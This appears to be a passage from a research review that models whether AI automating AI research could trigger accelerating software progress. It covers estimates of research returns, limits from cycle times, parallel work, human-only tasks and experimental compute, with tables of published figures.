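The equation L = K·A assumes that A measures how efficiently a model runs, but most of the evidence is about how efficiently developers can train one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden infer from the Chinchilla results that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. At the low end of that range, the workforce grows only with the square root of training efficiency, and r would have to exceed two. However, developers can also use better training methods to make each automated researcher more capable, which the equation leaves out.

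Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that includes capability. Growth in efficiency accelerates if two elasticities sum to more than one. The first measures the direct effect of existing technology on the speed of progress, and the second measures its effect through more capable AI. In the simple model the sum is (1 − β) + λ, which gives the same threshold. Capability need not accelerate when efficiency does, as their formula C = min(A, T)·T illustrates.

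### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the equation also applies to research done by humans. If research input and efficiency have both grown exponentially for long enough, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. For example, if the number of human researchers doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 9 months, r is 12/9, or about 1.33. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and compare it with statistical methods that allow for random variation.

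| Estimate | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 | – |
| Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with hardware growing | – | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with hardware fixed | – | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with hardware fixed | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
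| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Efficiency of AI researchers | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI give further estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They use the number of published papers as the research input and get central estimates above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest, but all three are very uncertain.

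Nearly every range for r in the table includes 1, and the choice of input can move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. For a chess engine, the relevant input could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field the narrow measure often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. Faster growth in input means a lower r. The data may not settle the choice, since they often could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean research effort had no effect.

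Paper counts have a similar problem. The Transformer relies on "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured inputs at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew 1.3 log points a year and staff 0.85, for a weighted average of 1.15 if compute counts for two-thirds of research input. Efficiency grew about 1.1 log points a year, or threefold, so r is 0.96. Including academic research, which probably grew more slowly, would raise r. They also calculate that allowing for a fixed supply of experimental compute would reduce all their estimates to about a third of their size, putting every one below one.

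Any error in the measured rate of algorithmic progress produces a proportional error in r. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess when post-training is included, the same OpenAI figures would give an r of 2.0. If half of the measured gain came from larger training runs, as Forethought's calculation for 10^18-operation runs suggests, r would be 0.48. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also finds, using simulations, that the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. Growth accelerated in 49% of its simulations, in a model where acceleration also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

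Eth and Davidson get their range of 1 to 4 for r by starting with estimates for narrow fields and adjusting upwards. Besides computer vision and chess, they cite central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle. They argue that post-training and new capabilities could each raise r by up to a factor of two. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because growing compute may have helped researchers find better methods, both by allowing more experiments and by letting them work at new scales where easy ideas were still to be found.

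### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Davidson and Houlden make the same kind of adjustment step by step. They measure software by its value for research, so an improvement counts as one doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled | Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
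| Raised by 45% | Post-training improvements | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 | No new hardware scales to explore | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 | Returns worsen before AI automates research | 1.2 |

The large adjustments mostly cancel out, and several rest on judgement. The doubling for capability matters most. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without this doubling, the final figure would be 0.6 and growth would slow.

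They think r fairly likely exceeds one even if only the cost of running models counts, and estimate it at 1 to 2 on that basis. But this estimate omits the three downward adjustments in the table, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, and the improvement in intelligence is the hardest part to measure.

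Two models with the same r can also accelerate at different speeds. Davidson and Houlden assume that research labour accounts for half of software progress and experimental compute for the other half. With their median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 93% in the worked example, although r is 1.2 in both.

### How large and how fast the jump could be

No one expects efficiency to become infinite, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to their model. Each doubling of efficiency lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the software that first automates AI research.

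To get this range, they start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude. They add four to ten more orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second, so it may be severely short of data. Much of what people learn is also irrelevant to AI research, and software can use learning rules that a brain cannot.

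Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the estimate is mostly guesswork, and there is little historical evidence for gains of this size. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 is just under three orders of magnitude, less than half of their lowest figure. They are also estimating how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. This may have much more room for improvement than the compute needed for today's capability, so a ceiling of 16 orders of magnitude does not mean that the compute needed could fall that far.

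Because of the ceiling, growth stops accelerating well before progress stops. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, it drops below one a sixth of the way there. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, growth accelerates only until training efficiency has risen about 70-fold, and then slows. Davidson and Houlden note that the assumption of a steady decline could be wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse much earlier or hold up until software is close to its limit.

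Their simulation begins when an AI developer can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that this immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Compute stays fixed from then on. They draw the starting speed-up, r, the ceiling and the diminishing returns to parallel work at random from their ranges, and count how often several years of recent AI progress fit into a short period:

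| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress corresponds to a 1,000-fold rise. Davidson and Houlden note that GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT were also three years apart.

The feedback loop contributes little to the one-year results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up would deliver that in a year with no acceleration. Under their assumed range, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and a 17% chance of being at least 20-fold, which is enough for ten years of progress. These chances are almost the same as the simulated ones.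 Feedback matters more over four months, where a constant speed-up would give only a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten. A large jump within a year could therefore happen even if r is below one, provided that automation gives research a big enough initial boost.

### Whether improvement cycles can keep getting shorter

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each new AI system before it can help with the next. Ord argues that this delay largely determines whether a singularity is possible. If every cycle takes six months, only a finite number can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency cannot become infinite.

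Growth can still be extremely fast. If each cycle raises A by A², then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite after every cycle, whereas the continuous equation dA/dt = A², also starting from 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time.

For a singularity, cycle times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the first cycle takes six months and each later cycle takes half as long as the last, infinitely many cycles fit into a year. If the nth cycle instead takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), cycle times still shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite and there is no singularity. When the sum is finite, a singularity requires only that efficiency grow without bound over the cycles, so adding the same amount each cycle is enough.

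Ord considers the default for self-improvement to be growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, because cycle times are unlikely to approach zero. AI developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the cycles, settle into a fast exponential once they cannot get shorter, and finally level off at a ceiling.

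In the example with r at 1.2, suppose that each cycle doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. Efficiency growth accelerates for 3.7 years, by which time efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, and then stays at 16-fold a year. There is no longer a singularity at 7.5 years, but the compute needed for a fixed capability still falls very quickly.

Training time is the most obvious limit on how short the cycle can get, since training a frontier model takes months. Eth and Davidson argue that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency has risen 30-fold, a developer could train three times as fast and still have ten times as much effective compute for the model. Davidson and Houlden model this by assuming that each time the pace of progress doubles, one extra doubling of software is spent on shortening training. In the worked example, the pace would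 then double after 11 doublings instead of ten, and the singularity would come after 8.2 years instead of 7.5. Their simulation results also barely changed.

This treatment assumes that training can keep getting shorter indefinitely, which Ord doubts. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling on efficiency makes the disagreement less important in slow cases. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, efficiency would have to rise about 10^14-fold, near the top of their range for the ceiling, before doublings took only a week. With r at 2.4 and the same λ, a gain of about 11,000-fold would be enough, so a limit on training time would matter much sooner.

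Ord's other objection is that these models describe more AI labour, not more intelligent AI. The difference matters because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord accepts that the models may give a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, so even unlimited effective compute might not produce good performance in fields where nobody can reliably score the results.

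Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a singularity lies ahead. An r above one is evidence for one, but the outcome depends on returns and cycle times at levels of technology that nobody has reached. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising at that pace, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a singularity.

### How many automated researchers can work at once

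A constant λ also implies that multiplying the number of researchers by a given factor always speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot hold indefinitely as researchers are added. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

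Many AI experiments consist of steps that depend on earlier results, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one faster. Adding researchers also has limits, because they have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. Trammell proposes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work together. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example.

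To add this to the equation, suppose that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^θ. If θ is one or more, that number keeps up with the growing workforce and nothing changes. If θ is below one, the number eventually becomes the limit, and the growth rate then varies with A^(λθ−β) instead of A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if θ exceeds 1/r, which is about 0.83 when r is 1.2. Between that threshold and one, growth accelerates more slowly than it would without the limit, and at the threshold it settles into a steady exponential.

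An r above one is therefore necessary for acceleration in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient, and estimates from human research provide little evidence about θ. Trammell thinks that historically a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating them. Automated researchers could raise the limit sharply at first, because copies can share code, records and context without years of education. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of adding more of them.

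Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress in a fixed time. Developers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination software.

### Feedback within and between laboratories

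Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. In the simple model, with A measured in logarithms, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r.

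The threshold is therefore not new, but χ makes explicit a cause of failure that the simple model does not show. AI systems could produce many good research ideas and still leave R below one if the developer were slow to check them or could not build them into the next model. In Burtsev's model, if each improvement takes a time τ to feed back into research, the rate at which improvements build on each other cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, however productive the research is. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 44% a year.

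Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can be self-amplifying together even if none of them is on its own. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.8, and each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. When both improve together, their combined reproduction number is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1. Their progress would then accelerate, even though measurements taken inside either laboratory would indicate that it should slow down.

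## When AI can do only part of the research

The models of self-improvement so far assume that AI systems do all the research, but people still do some of it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own work, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale systems up. If research cannot proceed without such steps, a shortage of people could limit it, however many automated researchers the chips can run.

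The Jones equation cannot show this problem, because it adds all researchers together. It implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than the scientist who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, as Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli uses the same three elements to model when progress would keep accelerating.

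### A model built from research tasks

Tadepalli keeps the Jones equation but replaces the number of researchers with research output, R:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

In this version A is the general level of AI technology, not algorithmic efficiency alone. R comes from many different tasks, which a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips carry out. Better technology raises R in two ways. It increases capability, α, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. The share that only people can do is

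1 − α = A^(−μ)

so a 1% rise in A shrinks it by μ%. Better technology also increases efficiency, the research output from each unit of inference compute on the tasks AI can do. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, so a 1% rise in A raises it by η%.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below one, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. Suppose a developer has 100 human researchers and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. If the developer divides people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, the model gives these levels of research output, measured in human researchers:

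| AI labour, in human researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 315 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 2,810 | 3,100 |
| 30,000 | 568 | 12,800 | 29,800 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold rise in efficiency less than doubles output, because people still have to do the other half. Unlimited AI labour would raise output to at most 591. With L people, this maximum is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

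If the chips supply only 300 researchers' worth of labour, wider capability also stops helping once output reaches 400, the total of human and AI labour. An AI system that learns new kinds of task does not increase the supply of AI labour, since the developer has to spread the same chips over more work.

As in the simpler model, growth accelerates only if R^λ rises faster than A^β. Once A is large, R grows with A^η if AI labour is the scarcer input, and with A^(μ/(1−σ)) if human labour is. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore has two conditions:

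λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

As before, λ is the elasticity of progress to research effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives two ratios that must both exceed one, the efficiency returns r_E = λη/β and the capability returns r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β). r_E is the r of the simpler model, applied to the efficiency of running AI researchers. r_C is the number of times the ceiling set by human labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

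Acceleration does not require AI to take over every task. In this model, the ceiling rises without limit as the human share shrinks, even though that share never reaches zero.

### How Tadepalli estimates the two returns

Each ratio can be calculated from past growth rates, in log points a year:

r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

r_C = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

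Tadepalli measures research input by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown by about 0.86 log points a year (2.4-fold) since late 2022. The growth rate for efficiency, 0.92 log points a year (2.5-fold), is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues that algorithms reduce the cost of answering science questions 3.2-fold a year. The rest is split equally among the threefold yearly fall in the training compute needed for language models, a 2.5-fold fall for computer vision, and the 1.1-fold gain that remains in language models after removing gains that depend on larger training runs. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r_E of 1.07.

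The human share is harder to measure, since nobody has a full record of which research tasks AI can do. Epoch AI has published a first list of the tasks in AI research, in six categories, partly so researchers can track the fraction AI has automated. Anthropic staff have rated 378 categories of the company's work, but Tadepalli could not use the ratings because Anthropic published only totals.

Tadepalli infers the human share from METR's time horizon instead. Suppose that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon h and none that is longer. If tasks count in proportion to the hours they take, the human share is the fraction of all working hours that goes into tasks longer than h. Tadepalli assumes that for long tasks this fraction has a Pareto tail, which means that it falls as a power of task length:

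1 − α ∝ h^(−k)

Fitting this curve to the METR tasks that people completed while being timed gives a k of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then shifts 60% of the work that people still do to AI. In METR's sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. With this k, people would still do 30% of the work at a horizon of eight hours, 12% at 16 hours and 5% at 32 hours.

The human share therefore shrinks k times as fast as the horizon grows. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs. Because the model holds chips fixed, Tadepalli counts only the 45.8% that earlier work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker implies came from better algorithms. The capability returns are then

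r_C = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, r_C | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so on these figures a shortage of AI labour is more likely to prevent acceleration than a shortage of human labour.

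At the central estimates, growth would also accelerate slowly. In the long run, the growth rate is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r_E − 1, which is 0.07 here, so doubling cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

### Why the 49% is not a probability

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and other defensible choices would change it. Leaving out the 1.1-fold gain, which is far below the other three efficiency estimates, would raise the central r_E to 1.26 and the share of draws in which r_E exceeds one from 56% to about 70%. Counting compute as well as staff as research input, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, would instead lower r_E to 0.80. Tadepalli also warns that the staff and price data cover different periods.

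The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw accelerates. Learning all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. Measuring time horizons more precisely would hardly help, because r_C is usually well above one.

### Whether the elasticities stay constant

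The model assumes that μ and η are the same at every level of technology, so it applies recent trends to much more advanced systems. The evidence on capability covers a narrow range. The estimate of k rests on 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. METR also chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to match how researchers divide their time.

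The estimate depends heavily on where the tail is assumed to start. It is 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 for those over two hours and 1.31 for those over four. If the tail followed a Pareto curve, these values would be about the same. The rise may be partly because the sample contains few very long tasks, in which case 1.31 is too high.

With k at 0.52, AI would take over only 30% of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubled, and r_C would be 1.37. If σ were also below about 0.47, r_C would fall below one. A σ that low is possible, since nobody has measured it for research tasks. Tadepalli borrowed the value of 0.61 from a model of AI automation across the whole economy.

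A constant μ also means that AI never takes over the last human tasks, which conflicts with some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. If AI could do every task, only the efficiency condition would matter, and the share of accelerating draws with Tadepalli's inputs would rise only from 49% to 56%.

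### Whether one scale of difficulty is enough

Using the time horizon to measure capability assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In OpenAI's data on its own research, AI's success rate varies widely by kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. Nguyen and Fithian found a weak relationship between human time and AI difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, but this matters less here because Tadepalli's tail starts at four hours.

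Tasks that need judgement are a more serious difficulty. Models failed to design useful evaluations for METR and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Choosing a research direction might take a person an afternoon and still be beyond a model that can write software for days. People would still have to do such tasks even if models could complete longer ones.

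If 10% of tasks always needed people and σ were 0.61, research output could never exceed about 370 times what the people would produce alone. If tasks could not replace each other at all (σ = 0), the limit would be ten times. Acceleration would eventually stop in either case, but the higher limit would allow a very large increase in research first.

Horizons may also grow more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect r_C, which depends only on how fast horizons grow. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish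 a trend, and r_C would stay above one unless horizons took longer than about 15 months to double.

### The missing uses of compute

Tadepalli's model assumes that compute is needed only to run automated researchers, not to train new models or test ideas, although Tadepalli considers experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The calibration may hide this problem, because developers made the measured efficiency gains while their supply of compute was growing. Even if both conditions hold, a shortage of chips for experiments or training could still prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

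It is unclear how likely this is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the roughly twofold speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. But Davidson thinks a compute shortage could still matter later, and that progress might depend on methods that only work in larger training runs. In a research note, METR (2026) lists data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as possible limits, but finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

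The model could also be too pessimistic in one respect. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's method would count this only as an efficiency gain on a task AI could already do. The prices and benchmark scores behind the efficiency estimate would probably reflect little of the improvement's value.

### The apple-picking model

Tadepalli assumes that automated researchers remain useful on any task they can do, so adding more always helps. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) assume that AI labour is plentiful but that each improvement can be found only once. They compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, so adding robots doesn't help once those branches are bare.

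Let m be the share of possible improvements that agents can reach. People can reach all of them. With x_H and x_A as spending on people and agents, and v_H and v_A as the rates at which each finds improvements, the share still to be found is

m·e^(−v_H·x_H − v_A·x_A) + (1 − m)·e^(−v_H·x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that the agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. A developer cannot shrink the second term by spending more on agents.

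Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. The developer should start by spending only on agents. After they have found about five-eighths of the improvements within their reach, or a quarter of the total, an extra dollar spent on people finds as many as one spent on agents, because people can also look among the other 60%. From then on, the developer should spend only on people.

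In this model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress, after which progress returns to the human pace. The compute needed for a fixed capability would drop soon after a new generation arrived and then fall at its earlier rate. Running more copies of the same agent on extra chips would not prolong the jump.

The model also suggests that time horizons are a flawed measure of the share of research AI can take over, because an agent's apparent ability depends on who has already worked on the problem. An agent may do well on software that only people have improved, but much worse once other agents have worked on it. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 an agent could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but that running it twice would not double the gain.

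The evidence they cite fits this pattern. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. In a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, two improvements made with AI cut training time by about 1% each, while Muon, an optimiser that people invented, cut it by 21%.

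These examples date from spring 2026 or earlier. By September, OpenAI reported that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That improvement is consistent with the apple-picking model, in which each generation reaches higher branches. A better test would be to run one AI system repeatedly on the same research problem and see whether its later runs add much less than its first. The result probably differs between areas of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to run out of ideas sooner in pre-training, where tests are slow and expensive, than in writing prompts and the software around a model, where agents can try many changes cheaply.

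Self-improvement is still possible if the improvements that agents find make the next generation more capable. According to Cunningham and Shetty, each doubling of the agents' time horizon must lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. If each doubling led to only 0.8 of a doubling, the gains (1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on) would add up to five doublings, making the horizon 32 times as long, and then progress would stall until people found something new. If each led to 1.2 doublings, the gains would grow with every generation. The outcome depends on how many fairly simple improvements are just beyond what current agents can find.

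## Whether experiments make computing power the bottleneck

Automated researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Nobody can reliably predict whether a change to a model's design or data will help, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. Most ideas fail. In Karpathy's test, the agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and algorithms that work only at large scale also came up in the interviews with AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* With a fixed stock of chips, the number of tests a developer can run might therefore limit progress, however many researchers it has.

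### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers spend far more compute on preparing for a final training run than on the run itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Morrison and colleagues could measure the share directly for Olmo 3.

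| Developer | R&D compute | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip hours | 17.8% |

The remainder covers experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Research runs tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

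The share of compute going to development seems to rise as training gets more complicated. In an earlier project, Morrison and colleagues found that development took about half of the compute. For Olmo 3, it took 69% in pre-training and over 91% in every stage of post-training. Much of this compute may go into a few large runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that for Moshi, a speech model, 13% of runs used 89% of the compute, while the smallest 42% of runs used almost none.

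If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending equals the elasticity of research output with respect to that input. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending therefore implies that 1% more compute raises research output by about 0.67%. This figure applies to small changes from today's mix of compute and labour. If labour grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed, the effect on research output would depend on how well labour can replace compute.

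### The limit on extra labour

Economists usually model this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, E is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour (human or AI) and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). E, L and R all equal 1 today. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches a^(1/ρ). With equal weights (a = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's output.

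| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

When labour can barely substitute for compute, even unlimited labour adds only 8%. The limit also depends heavily on the weights given to compute and labour. If compute's weight is two-thirds, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the limit at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

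A ceiling on research output would still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, β is 0.72, and research suddenly and permanently becomes 32 times as fast. Efficiency would rise about 94-fold in the first year, 2.5-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. By the third year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would be falling more slowly than it does now, because ideas would have become harder to find and research output could not rise to compensate.

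*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives when growth would keep accelerating if experimental compute is fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above one, r must exceed one, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly one, r must exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is compute's weight, so the threshold is 3 when that weight is two-thirds. If σ is below one, no positive r is enough. Growth would then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, and in that case human researchers alone could set off the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

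### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, one for each company in each year covered. Their method relies on relative prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. For a company that minimises costs,

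ln(E/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

where H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and compute per employee quadruples, σ is 2.

They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. By this estimate, compute and labour are good substitutes, and a shortage of experimental compute would not stop acceleration.

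The second version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It therefore uses as its input the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to the company's research compute divided by the training compute of its models. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Even if σ were about 0.7, the top of a rough 95% range, the gain from unlimited labour would be limited to about sixfold with equal weights.

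The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same trend, which is that the companies' spending shifted from wages towards compute over the period. In the first version, each operation became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies were moving towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. In the second version, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies therefore spent a growing share on an input whose relative price was rising, which suggests they could not do without it.

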